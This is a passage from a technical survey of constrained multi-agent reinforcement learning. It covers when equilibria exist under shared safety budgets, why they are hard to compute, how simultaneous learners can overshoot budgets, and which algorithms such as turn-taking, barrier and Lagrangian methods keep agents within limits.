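Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists under weaker conditions. Each agent's feasible choices must form a convex set when the others' choices are fixed, and its reward must be concave in its own choice. Wherever a shared constraint is tight, each agent must also have a direction in which it can move to loosen the constraint. The two-agent game meets these conditions because reward and cost are linear in each of $p$ and $q$, and either agent can lower the cost by choosing action 2 less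 often.

Their theorem covers feasible sets made up of separate pieces. In one example, two agents choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the constraints force both numbers to be above $\tfrac12$ or both below it. An agent that chooses exactly $\tfrac12$ leaves the other with no feasible response, so neither classical theorem applies.

The usual proof, in which all agents respond at once, fails here because simultaneous responses can break the shared constraint. In the two-agent game, suppose the agents start at $p=q=\tfrac12$. Each agent's best response is always to choose action 2, but if both do, the cost is 1, which is above the bound. If they respond in turn, the first moves to $p=1$ and the second then stays at $q=\tfrac12$, which is feasible. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore let the agents respond one after another. They show that each connected piece of the feasible set can be shrunk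 continuously to a point without leaving the original piece, and a fixed-point theorem for such sets then gives an equilibrium.

The theorem does not extend directly to Markov games, because an agent's return in those games is generally not concave in its own policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case open. Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to find. Finding even a feasible starting point is NP-hard with shared constraints of this kind. Two-player zero-sum games are usually tractable, but they become intractable if the players have separate constraints that depend on each other's choices.

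### Safety as part of the utility

A convex Markov game replaces each agent's sum of rewards with a utility that can be any continuous function of all agents' state-action frequencies, as long as it is concave in that agent's own. Such a utility can reward varied behaviour or behaviour close to a human's. Gemp and colleagues, who introduced these games in 2025, include safety as a loss in the utility instead of a hard bound.

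They prove that a pure equilibrium always exists. "Pure" here means that each agent commits to one policy, which may choose actions at random, instead of drawing a policy at random before the start. This avoids the problem with the robot that drew its policy before starting. The proof is harder than for ordinary Markov games because an agent's best responses form a convex set when written as state-action frequencies but not when written as policies, and because the usual recursive equation for the value of a state is no longer available.

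Their theorem also implies that an equilibrium exists under hard budgets if each agent can always stay a margin $\zeta$ under its budget. Let an agent's utility be its reward minus $k$ times any excess over its budget. This utility is concave in the agent's own frequencies, so the game has an equilibrium for every $k$. Suppose $k$ is greater than $1/\zeta$ times the difference between each agent's highest and lowest possible rewards. An agent that is over budget can then increase its utility by mixing in enough of the safe policy to remove the excess, because it loses less reward than the penalty it avoids. No agent is therefore over budget at an equilibrium of the penalised game, which makes that equilibrium a constrained Nash equilibrium.

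Without a margin, no penalty is steep enough to make the agents meet the bound exactly. In the robot and forklift game with $b=0$ and $k$ above 1, the penalised equilibrium is $a=\tfrac12$, $w=1/k$, with a cost of $1/(2k)$. Raising $k$ shrinks the violation but never removes it.

Barakat and colleagues extended the framework in 2026 to utilities that depend on the other agents' frequencies, such as how evenly a team of patrol robots covers an area. The utility must be concave in all the frequencies together, which rules out a simple product of two agents' frequencies. They prove that if the agents visit every state with positive probability, the equilibria are exactly the points where the gradient gives no agent a direction in which to improve its own policy. An agent therefore cannot get stuck at a policy that is locally best but not a best response. They also prove that at least one equilibrium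 remains an equilibrium from every starting state. This property can easily fail under expected budgets, as Haviv's example showed for a single agent.

### Equilibria with a shared signal

In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light sends each agent a signal, which lets the agents coordinate without knowing each other's plans. No agent gains by responding to its signal differently. Boufous and colleagues define a constrained version that considers only changes of strategy whose result is feasible. The shared fair coin in the two-agent game is such a device, and each agent does best to follow it because a mismatch earns only 2.

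Constraints can also create equilibria by ruling out the changes that would upset them. Boufous and colleagues consider two drivers at a crossing where a light shows green to one and red to the other, and exactly one driver must cross. "Go on green" is an equilibrium, and so is "go on red", because a driver who alone switched to the normal rule would cause a collision or leave both waiting, both of which violate the constraint. Boufous and colleagues prove more generally that tightening a constraint never removes an equilibrium that remains feasible.

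Constraints can create equilibria that are bad for everyone. In another of their examples, each of two drivers can be aggressive or peaceful. Both earn 8 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that driver earns 10 and the other earns 3. In one equilibrium under a constraint chosen for illustration, both drivers are aggressive at the same time a third of the time, and each earns 4.33 on average. Either driver could earn 4.67 by always being peaceful, but the constraint forbids that change.

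Boufous and colleagues state that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists whenever the set of feasible probability distributions is non-empty, compact and convex. Their proof uses a map that adjusts a distribution towards profitable feasible changes, and it relies on this map being continuous. But a change can abruptly become infeasible as the distribution varies, so the map need not be continuous, and the proof seems to need a further argument.

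### Why the best equilibrium is hard to compute

Without constraints, correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. They form a convex set described by linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the best one for any linear objective, such as total reward. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that this no longer holds when the constraints are coupled. Phi is the set of changes an agent may consider, each of which turns a recommended action into a probability distribution over actions. If Phi contains every such change, a constrained Phi-equilibrium is the constrained version of a correlated equilibrium.

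In their counterexample, two players share a cost whose expected value must not exceed 0. Player 1 can work or rest and earns nothing either way. Player 2 can hurry or go slowly, and earns 1 only by hurrying while player 1 works. The cost is 1 when player 1 works and player 2 hurries, $-\tfrac12$ when player 1 works and player 2 goes slowly, and $-1$ whenever player 1 rests.

In one equilibrium, player 1 always works and player 2 hurries a third of the time, which brings the cost to 0. In another, player 1 always rests and player 2 always goes slowly, and player 2 gets no reward whatever it does. An even mixture of the two has a cost of $-\tfrac12$ and gives player 2 a reward of $\tfrac16$. This mixture is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can raise its reward to $\tfrac12$ by always hurrying, which raises the cost only to 0. Player 1's rest lowers the cost, so player 2 can take more risk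 without exceeding the limit, much as safe answers offset unsafe ones in a language model trained to a safe average.

Finding a good equilibrium is then difficult. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy can guarantee an approximate equilibrium worth any fixed fraction, however small, of the best one.

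They also identify easier cases. If the number of constraints is fixed, they can compute an approximately optimal equilibrium in polynomial time. Their method assigns each player multipliers for its best feasible change. A Slater-like margin $\rho$ keeps the sum of a player's multipliers at or below $1/\rho$, so a finite grid covers the possible values closely enough. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem is a linear program, and the method solves one for each combination on the grid. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints.

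The set of equilibria becomes convex again if the safety cost of a player's deviation does not depend on what the others do. One example is a limit on each player's own energy use, when players must decide whether to follow the device before they see its signal. An optimal equilibrium can then be computed exactly in polynomial time. A limit on collisions does not meet the condition, because collisions depend on what the other players do. These results are for one-shot games, but non-convexity is also a problem in Markov games. Bernasconi and colleagues criticise an earlier method for constrained Markov games because its output satisfies the equilibrium conditions only in expectation, which is not enough when the set of equilibria is not convex.

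### Limits that no run may exceed

McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step of every run. Equilibria can be easier to compute under this constraint than under a limit on expected cost.

In the two-agent game, an anytime limit of $\tfrac12$ means that the agents may never both choose action 2. If one agent chooses action 2 with any positive probability, the other must always choose action 1. In the only remaining equilibrium, both agents always choose action 1, which earns 3. The curve disappears, so the question of how to divide the budget no longer arises.

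Such a limit also removes the obstacle in the example of the two players who work and hurry. If two distributions never produce a forbidden combination of actions, neither does their average. A cautious outcome cannot offset a risky one, so a change that is safe under the average is safe under both distributions. If both are equilibria, the change gains nothing under either, and so nothing under the average. The correlated equilibria of a one-shot game with forbidden combinations therefore form a convex set. Once the designer has chosen which combinations of actions occur, the equilibrium conditions are linear.

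Over several steps, the agents can include the cost so far in the state. The limit then becomes a list of forbidden combinations of actions for each state and running total, and the designer can work backwards from the last step, solving one small game at a time. A limit on expected cost does not split up in this way, because the acceptable risk in one branch depends on the risk in all the others.

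Suppose the two agents play twice and may choose action 2 together at most once. In the second round, they earn 4 if they have not yet used this allowance and 3 if they have. In the first round, choosing 2 together therefore gives a total of $4+3$, choosing 1 together gives $3+4$, and a mismatch gives $2+4$. It is an equilibrium for both to choose 2 first and then 1. This earns 3.5 per round, as much as with a shared coin, and no run exceeds the limit.

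This approach has its own drawbacks. As with a single agent, the number of possible running totals can make the problem intractable. Every agent must also know the running total, including the other agents' contributions. And an anytime limit of 0 gives an agent no margin, so if only one agent has this limit, there may be no equilibrium, as with the robot and the forklift.

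## What happens to the bounds while several agents learn

At a constrained Nash equilibrium, every agent stays within its budgets. While the agents are still learning, each computes its next policy from what the others did last, but the others may change their policies at the same time. The agents can then exceed a budget together even if each solves its own induced CMDP exactly.

### When both agents switch at once

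In the two-agent game with a duality gap, the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their common reward is $3-p-q+3pq$, and the cost $pq$ may be at most $\tfrac12$. At $p=q=\tfrac12$, the cost is $\tfrac14$, and each agent's best feasible reply is to choose action 2 with probability 1. If both switch at once, the cost rises to 1, twice the budget.

In the next round, each agent faces a partner that always chooses action 2, so its best feasible reply is to go back to $\tfrac12$. Both do so, and the cycle repeats. Each agent expects a cost of $\tfrac12$ in every round, but the actual cost alternates between 1 and $\tfrac14$, averaging 0.625. The average reward is 3.375, more than the 3.086 that the best feasible independent policies earn, so a designer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

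Other starting points have the same problem. Let $p=q=x$, with $x$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The best feasible reply to $x$ is $1/(2x)$, and the best feasible reply to that is $x$ again, so the cost alternates between $x^2$ and $1/(4x^2)$. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, which gives

$$\frac12\left(x^2+\frac{1}{4x^2}\right)\ \ge\ \sqrt{x^2\cdot\frac{1}{4x^2}}=\frac12.$$

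The two sides are equal only if the two costs are equal, which means $x=\sqrt{1/2}$. From any other start in this range, the agents exceed the budget on average. If they start between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$, they enter the cycle between $\tfrac12$ and 1. If they start below $\tfrac13$, both drop to 0 and stay there.

The size of the violation depends on how the agents' behaviour combines. The two repair robots share a budget of 0.2 on the sum of their damage frequencies. If both start with "always slow", each finds the whole budget unused and uses all of it, so the total is 0.4. Each then finds nothing left and returns to "always slow". The total averages exactly 0.2 over the rounds, although it is twice the budget in every second round. With three robots, the total rises to 0.6, and each robot then has no feasible reply because the other two already exceed the budget. If the robots fall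 back on "always slow" in that case, the total averages 0.3.

Smaller steps help in the two-agent game. If each agent moves only halfway to its best feasible reply, the rule becomes

$$x\leftarrow\frac12\left(x+\frac1{2x}\right),$$

which is Newton's method for computing $\sqrt{1/2}$. From $\tfrac12$, the agents move to 0.75, then 0.7083, then 0.7071. The cost is 0.5625 after the first step and 0.5017 after the second, so the agents approach the budget from above and are never quite within it. They also need to know their best replies exactly, and both must follow the same rule.

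### Taking turns

If only one agent changes its policy at a time, its forecast of the cost is correct. In the two-agent game, turn-taking from $p=q=\tfrac12$ leads to the feasible pair $(1,\tfrac12)$, but the first mover uses all the remaining slack in the bound, and the reward rises no further than 3. From $p=q=0.6$, the same procedure reaches a reward of 3.067, so the result depends on where the agents start.

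Alatur and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, CA-CMPG, for constrained Markov potential games. A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ of all the agents' policies. When only one agent changes its policy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. In a cooperative game, $\Phi$ is the common return. The two repair robots have separate rewards, but neither affects the other's reward, so they also play a potential game, in which $\Phi$ can be the sum of their returns.

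The agents start from a feasible joint policy and repeat three steps:

1. Each agent computes a nearly best feasible reply while all the others keep their policies fixed.
2. The agents compare how much each would gain.
3. The agent with the largest gain switches, and the others stay as they are. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the procedure stops.

Every switch raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, $\Phi$ can rise by at most $nH$ in total. The agents therefore stop within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, at a feasible policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$. For two agents, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 400 rounds.

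The rule in the third step also determines which robot gets a shared budget. If a fast move earns the second repair robot 5 instead of 3 and both robots start with "always slow", the second would gain 1.4 by taking the whole budget, while the first would gain only 0.6. The second robot therefore goes first and takes the whole budget, as at the normalised equilibrium. When the gains are equal, the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily, so one of two identical robots earns 1.6 and the other earns 1.

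The policies must also stay feasible at every step for the algorithm to work. Alatur and colleagues warn that if an agent's solver returns policies that are slightly over budget, the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible policy that is not an equilibrium. For instance, if the first robot overshoots to a damage frequency of 0.21, the second has no feasible reply. The first could return to 0.2, but that would lower its reward, and the algorithm accepts only changes that raise it.

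A feasible starting point may be hard to find when there are several budgets. One easy case is a team whose agents have separate transitions and whose costs are sums of one term per agent, because each agent can then lower its own contribution without knowing what the others do.

If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to learn from samples. Alatur and colleagues give two bounds, which are shown here without logarithmic factors and the numbers of agents, states and actions:

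$$\frac{H^8}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2}\quad\text{with a simulator},\qquad \frac{H^{10}}{\varepsilon^5c^2}\quad\text{with safe exploration}.$$

The simulator can return a sample for any state and joint action, so the agents can try dangerous actions there without harm. Without the simulator, they learn only by acting, and every policy they run stays within the budget with high probability. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 8 times as many samples with the simulator and 32 times as many without it. Both sample bounds grow with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of the product. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 instead of almost ten million.

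The constants $\zeta$ and $c$ are Slater margins. With a simulator, each agent must be able to bring the cost at least $\zeta$ below the budget whatever the others do. In the two-agent game this margin is $\tfrac12$, because either agent can reduce the cost to 0 by choosing action 1. The repair robots fail this condition, because one robot that always moves fast exceeds the shared budget alone. Safe exploration requires a margin $c$ only when the others' current policies are part of a feasible joint policy, but each agent must already know a policy that achieves it. The robots fail this condition too, because when one uses the whole budget, the other has no margin. The algorithm for known transitions still applies to them, because it requires only a feasible start.

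*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) also updates one agent after another, but in cooperative games where the limit applies in every state instead of to expected cost. The agents learn safety policies to identify states from which the team can remain safe, and task policies to pursue the reward without breaking the constraints. If one agent's update is feasible, the next agent starts from a feasible joint policy, so the joint policy stays feasible through the whole sequence.

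### Why a common multiplier does not hold the agents in place

Turn-taking becomes slow with many agents, and rivals may refuse to wait. Instead, all agents can share the same multiplier and improve their policies at the same time. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for cooperative teams, with one multiplier for each common constraint. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu) also uses a primal-dual framework.

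The two-agent game shows what can go wrong near the best independent equilibrium, $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}$. There the common multiplier is $3-\sqrt2$, or about 1.586. Write $p=\sqrt{1/2}+u$ and $q=\sqrt{1/2}+v$. At this multiplier, the priced reward is exactly

$$4.5-\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,uv.$$

The priced reward doesn't change if only one agent moves, because $u$ or $v$ is then 0. It rises if both agents move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions, so the equilibrium is a saddle point.

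Agents that follow the gradient move away from a saddle. With step size $\eta$, the first agent adds $\eta\sqrt2\,v$ to $u$ and the second adds $\eta\sqrt2\,u$ to $v$. The difference between $u$ and $v$ shrinks, but their sum grows by a factor of $1+\sqrt2\,\eta$ each step. If $\eta=0.1$ and both agents start 0.01 above the equilibrium, then after 26 steps they always choose action 2, at twice the budget. If both start 0.01 below it, then after 33 steps they always choose action 1, and the reward is 3.

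Updating the multiplier as well does not remove the problem. Let $s=u+v$, let $m$ be the multiplier's distance from $3-\sqrt2$, and let $\kappa$ be the speed at which it responds to excess cost. For small deviations and small steps,

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\sqrt2\,(s-m),\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt2}\,s.$$

The growth rates $g$ of this system satisfy $g^2-\sqrt2\,g+\kappa=0$. The two solutions add up to $\sqrt2$, so at least one has a positive real part whatever $\kappa$ is. The agents move directly away from the equilibrium if the multiplier responds slowly, and spiral outwards if it responds quickly.

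A zero duality gap would not be enough either. Alatur and colleagues change the game so that a mismatch earns 3 instead of 2. The reward is then $3+pq$, and both the best feasible reward and the dual value are 3.5. But at the best multiplier, 1, the Lagrangian is 3.5 for every pair of policies. These include $p=q=\tfrac12$, which is feasible but not an equilibrium, since either agent could still use more of the budget. In this game the equation for the growth rates is $g^2+\kappa=0$, so to a first approximation the agents circle the symmetric equilibrium without approaching it.

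### Simultaneous learning without turns

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) proves convergence to an approximate constrained equilibrium even though all agents update at once. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

Their method adds a penalty for moving far from the current policies. In the two-agent game, with current probabilities $p_t$ and $q_t$, let

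$$d=\frac w2\left((p-p_t)^2+(q-q_t)^2\right).$$

The next pair of policies maximises the reward minus $d$, subject to

$$pq+d+\beta\le\tfrac12,$$

where $\beta$ is a small safety margin. If $w$ is above 3, the penalty outweighs the term $3pq$, which caused the saddle, and the problem has a single best solution. Since $d$ is never negative, this solution has a cost of at most $\tfrac12-\beta$. The penalty disappears as the policies settle, so it does not distort the final result.

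No agent can solve this joint problem alone because none sees the others' policies, so each takes small steps using only its own part of the gradient. An agent steps towards more reward if the measured cost is low enough, and towards less cost otherwise. All agents see the same cost, so they can make the same choice without communicating. This is why the method requires a shared cost function. Agents with different limits on that cost can agree to use the strictest one. Jordan and colleagues leave separate cost functions to future work.

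The proof requires the agents to start with a policy strictly within the budget, and it requires a uniform Slater condition. From every strictly feasible policy, the agents must be able to find another whose cost plus the distance penalty is at least $\zeta$ below the budget, with the same $\zeta$ for every starting policy. This rules out policies from which the agents could regain a margin only by moving to a distant policy. The two-agent game satisfies the condition. With $w=6$, for example, the agents can always get at least $\tfrac1{14}$ below the budget. The proof also assumes that episodes may start in any state that the agents can reach.

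With exact gradients, the number of updates grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. When the agents estimate gradients from episodes, the number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^7$, so halving the error takes 128 times as many samples, compared with 32 for the turn-based method with safe exploration. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the policies reached during learning, though not necessarily the last, is an approximate equilibrium. When the agents learn from samples, this guarantee holds in expectation.

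Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that the small steps inside each update may produce policies that exceed the budget. An agent that runs those intermediate policies in the real world to estimate its gradients is therefore not safe throughout training.

The agents are also less independent than they seem. At the end of each update, each agent chooses one of the intermediate policies at random, and the analysis assumes that they all choose the same one. They could do this by agreeing on a list of random numbers in advance, but that list is a shared signal. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running the same algorithm may itself count as implicit coordination.

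### A barrier that keeps every step feasible

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid unsafe intermediate steps in potential games that the agents play without changing states. Each agent adds a logarithmic barrier to its reward, which in the two-agent game is

$$\eta\log\left(\tfrac12-pq\right).$$

This term falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. It has the same effect on the gradient as a multiplier of $\eta/(\tfrac12-pq)$, which rises as soon as the margin shrinks, whereas an ordinary multiplier rises only after the agents exceed the budget.

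With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $p=q=\tfrac12$, sufficiently small gradient steps take the agents to about $p=q=0.658$, where the cost is 0.43 and the reward is 2.98. The barrier has turned the saddle into a local maximum, so small disturbances die out. Either agent could still gain 0.1, exactly $\eta$, by using the rest of the budget. With $\eta=0.01$, the agents settle closer to the limit and their reward rises to 3.08.

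The step size must shrink with the margin, because a step that is safe far from the limit could cross it when the agents are close. Jordan and Kamgarpour choose the step size so that no step can use more than half the current margin, even when all agents move together. Each agent can compute this step size from the constraint values it observes. The agents need about $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds and stay within the budget in every round.

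This is the strongest safety guarantee here for agents that move simultaneously, but it requires exact gradients, a known feasible starting point and bounds on how quickly rewards and costs can change. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy estimates to future work. Like their existence theorem, the convergence proof does not extend directly to Markov games.

### Solving a new priced game in every round

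*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Lagrangian game, a game without budgets in which the agents' rewards already include the safety costs, weighted by multipliers. A later paper, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, extends the approach from global constraints to limits on individual agents that depend on what the others do. In this version, each agent has its own multipliers. The agents solve the Lagrangian game, simulate it to measure their rewards and violations, adjust their multipliers and solve the new game.

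The policies converge to a nonstationary feasible Nash equilibrium, in which the agents keep changing their behaviour over time. This can be an advantage, as the two-agent game shows. Suppose the agents always select the equilibrium of the priced game that is best for the team. They both choose action 2 if the multiplier is below 1 and action 1 if it is above 1. The multiplier soon moves back and forth around 1, and because both agents can see it, they switch actions together. Their long-run averages therefore match those of a team with a shared coin.

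The agents meet the budget only on average over the long run. With a multiplier that starts at 0 and a step size of 0.1, their cost is twice the budget for about the first 20 rounds and later returns to that level every second round.

The outcome also depends on how the agents choose among equilibria of the priced game. When both choose action 2, neither gains by switching alone until the multiplier reaches 2. When both choose action 1, neither gains by switching alone at any multiplier. Agents that start each round from their previous policies would therefore stay with action 2 for about 40 rounds, then switch to action 1 and never leave it, ending with a cost of 0 and a reward of 3. Agents that follow different selection rules could choose different equilibria in the same round.

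### Agents that share information with their neighbours

In a large network, it may be impractical for every agent to know the global state or a common multiplier. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, study cooperative agents that maximise their average return, each under its own safety constraint. An agent's policy can depend on the states and policy parameters of agents up to a set number of links away.

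Each agent sends its true policy parameters and multiplier only to its immediate neighbours. It keeps estimates of these values for all other agents and updates them by averaging with its neighbours' estimates. The estimates approach the true values even if the communication links change over time, as long as the links connect all the agents over every sufficiently long period. Agents share states, actions and rewards beyond their immediate neighbours, but still only within a fixed neighbourhood.

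Ignoring distant agents introduces an error into the policy gradient. If policies depend only on immediate neighbours, the bound on this error contains the factor $\gamma^{k+1}$, where $k$ is the extra distance over which an agent collects rewards. With $k=10$, the factor is 0.31 for $\gamma=0.9$ but 0.90 for $\gamma=0.99$. An agent may therefore need information from much of the network in problems with a long horizon.

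The convergence theorem covers only the policy part of the problem. At some point during training, the agents reach policies that no small change would improve much at the current multipliers. Dai and colleagues state that such a point need not be feasible, and they leave a bound on violations to future work. The unsafe solution of the two-agent game's dual problem is one such point.

### Learning correlated policies

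Multipliers have better theoretical support when the agents may correlate their actions. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) proves that the Lagrangian for its version of correlated equilibrium has no duality gap. Its primal-dual algorithm returns a policy whose constraint violation falls as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of training rounds. This bound covers only the returned policy, so the agents can still violate the constraints during training.

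*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hakami and Dehghan, 2014) shows how agents can learn such policies without a traffic light or other device. In the analysis, each agent assumes that a referee recommends actions and that all the others obey. The agent then faces a single-agent CMDP, where multipliers do work.

In practice, there is no referee. Each agent watches what the others do and shifts towards actions it regrets not having taken, without needing to know the others' rewards. All agents react to the same observed history, which takes the referee's place.

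The algorithm updates action probabilities fastest, estimates of the actions' long-run values more slowly, and multipliers slowest. The slower quantities barely change while the faster ones adjust, which limits the problem of learning against a moving target. The agents converge to the set of correlated equilibria as the number of steps goes to infinity, but the theorem does not bound the safety cost they incur along the way.

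The table compares the methods by what they demand of the agents and when the safety guarantee applies.

| Method | Coordination | What an agent observes | When the budget holds | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues, safe exploration | Turns and a comparison of gains | State, own reward, shared costs | Throughout, with high probability | Markov potential games |
| Jordan and colleagues | Same algorithm and shared random choices | State, own actions and rewards, shared cost | Not at every intermediate step | Markov potential games with a common cost |
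| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Same algorithm | Own reward gradient, shared constraints and their gradients | In every round | One-shot potential games |
| *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* | Joint solution of each priced game | Own rewards and violations in simulated runs | In the long run | Markov games with local, coupled constraints |
| Dai and colleagues | Messages between neighbours | Nearby states, actions and rewards | No guarantee | Cooperative networks |
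| Hakami and Dehghan | None beyond the shared learning rule | State, own rewards and costs, all actions | In the limit | General-sum Markov games |

### Learning against an opponent

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the agents have no common potential to climb, and they move differently around a saddle. Suppose that in the earlier calculation the second agent tries to lower the priced reward instead of raising it. The first agent still adds $\eta\sqrt2\,v$ to $u$, but the second now subtracts $\eta\sqrt2\,u$ from $v$. If the steps are very small, the agents circle the saddle instead of leaving it, and their average position over a full circle is the saddle. Larger steps make them spiral outwards.

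For this reason, guarantees in zero-sum games often concern totals or averages over many rounds. Jordan and colleagues cite regret guarantees for two-player zero-sum constrained Markov games played in episodes. In these games, each player has its own transition probabilities, which neither player knows at first. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the signals that determine the constraint are random.

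Because the transitions are separate, each player again chooses its occupancy measure from a fixed convex set. The players' expected reward is then linear in each player's own frequencies, and the algorithm can handle the constraint with a multiplier.

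## Guarantees that hold whatever the other agents do

Methods for groups of learners require the agents to take turns, run the same algorithm or share a multiplier. A rival firm's car, for example, may do none of these. An agent that can't rely on the others needs to know how much reward it can secure within its budget whatever they do.

### The price of caution

Suppose the forklift beside the repair robot can set the chance $d$ that a fast move causes damage to any value between 0.5 and 1. To guarantee that it stays within its budget of 0.1, the robot must plan for a forklift that always crosses, which makes $d=1$. Its best response is then to move fast with probability only 1/9.

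If the forklift in fact keeps clear, so that $d=0.5$, this caution reduces what the robot earns from 1.3 to about 1.16 per step. For every 18 visits to the normal state, it averages 16 slow moves, two fast moves and one breakdown, earning 22 over 19 steps. It leaves almost half of its budget unused.

A robot can avoid this loss by tracking the share of its steps so far that were spent on repair. It moves fast only when a breakdown would leave that share at 10% or less, and otherwise moves slowly. The limit then holds at every point in every run, whatever the forklift does.

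| Robot's rule | Damaged, $d=0.5$ | Reward, $d=0.5$ | Damaged, $d=1$ | Reward, $d=1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast with probability 2/9 | 10% | 1.30 | 18% | 1.18 |
| Fast with probability 1/9 | 5.3% | 1.16 | 10% | 1.10 |
| Fast when the count allows | 10% | 1.30 | 10% | 1.10 |

A forklift that learns the counting rule can still exploit it, because the rule is deterministic. If the forklift crosses only when the robot is about to move fast, the robot earns 1.1, even though the forklift crosses on only one in nine visits to the normal state. If the forklift crossed equally often but at random times, the best fixed policy would earn 1.26. To earn more than the worst-case reward, an agent therefore needs both memory and randomness.

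### Steering an average towards a target

David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability applies to repeated games in which an agent receives several payoffs at once in each round, such as a reward and a safety cost. A set of payoff combinations is approachable if the agent can make its average payoffs converge to that set, whatever the other agents do.

For example, a patrol robot decides each night whether to enter a room, while a person decides whether to work there. The room counts as checked if either of them is inside, and the robot then gets a reward of 1. Entering while the person is there disturbs them and has a cost of 1. The robot may disturb the person on at most a quarter of nights.

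If the robot enters with the same probability every night, that probability can be at most ¼, because the person might always be there. If the room is in fact always empty, the robot then checks it on only a quarter of nights. With memory, the robot can guarantee checks on three quarters of nights. Let $a$ be the amount by which its average reward so far falls short of ¾, and $b$ the amount by which its average cost exceeds ¼. Blackwell's method finds the point of the target set nearest to the current averages and draws a line through it, at right angles to the direction back to the set. The robot then chooses an entry probability $p$ for which the next night's expected payoffs lie on the far side of this line, whether or not the person is there. When $a$ and $b$ are both positive, this means

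$$\frac34-\frac{b}{4a}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac14+\frac{a}{4b}.$$

Some $p$ satisfies this, because the two limits are compatible whenever $(a-b)^2\ge0$, which is always true. If the shortfall and the excess are equal, the robot enters with probability ½. If only the disturbances are too frequent, it enters with probability at most ¼, and if only the checks are too rare, with probability at least ¾. The averages move towards the target, and chance matters less as the number of nights grows. The robot cannot guarantee more than ¾, because if the person comes on a random half of nights, the budget lets the robot enter on only half of them.

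*Guaranteed Performance Regions in Markovian Systems with Competing Decision Makers* (Shimkin and Shwartz, 1993) extends the method to Markov systems, where an action also affects later states. It assumes that the system keeps returning to some fixed state, quickly enough on average, however the agents behave. At each return, the agent compares its averages with the target and picks a stationary rule to follow until the next return. The repair robot could do this at each visit to its normal state, which is never more than two steps away. The assumption would fail if the forklift could block the repair bay forever.

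Shimkin and Shwartz prove that, for any convex target, either the agent can approach the target or the others can use a stationary strategy to keep the agent's averages a fixed distance away from it. A designer checking whether a budget is safe against every possible learner therefore needs to consider only stationary opponents. The calculation can still be hard because it involves the values of many zero-sum stochastic games, which no finite algorithm can compute exactly in general. The agent is free to pursue other goals once its averages are inside the target.

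Shimkin and Shwartz give the example of a queue whose server can work slowly or fast, and can change speed only when the queue is empty. Customers who find a queue may leave. Suppose a customer arrives with probability 0.4 in each period. Slow service is free and succeeds with probability 0.5, while fast service costs 0.8 per attempt and succeeds with probability 0.8. The server can use their rule to guarantee that it serves at least one customer every four periods at an average cost of at most 1/6, whatever the customers decide.

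Shimkin (1994), in *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*, then treats the budget as a limit and maximises the reward within it. Under similar recurrence conditions, a zero-sum game with limits on one player's average costs has a value, which is the reward that player can guarantee within its budget. The optimal strategies he finds are non-stationary. For example, the patrol robot can guarantee ¾ with memory but only ¼ with a fixed probability.

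### The best reward in hindsight

The guaranteed value is a modest goal when the other agents are not trying to do harm. A more ambitious goal is to do as well as if the agent had known in advance how often the others would take each action and had chosen its best fixed policy within the budget. Without a budget, an agent in a repeated game can achieve this goal in the long run. *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes* extends the approach to stochastic games without budgets.

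Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that a limit on long-run average cost can make this goal impossible. In their counterexample, an agent and an opponent, called Nature, each choose between two actions, and the agent's average cost must not exceed 0.

| Agent's action | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
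| Cautious | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

Let $q$ be the share of rounds in which Nature plays column 2. If $q$ is at most ½, an agent that knew $q$ could always be bold and earn 1. If $q$ is larger, it could be bold in only a share $1/(2q)$ of the rounds, and its best reward would be $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2q}-q$.

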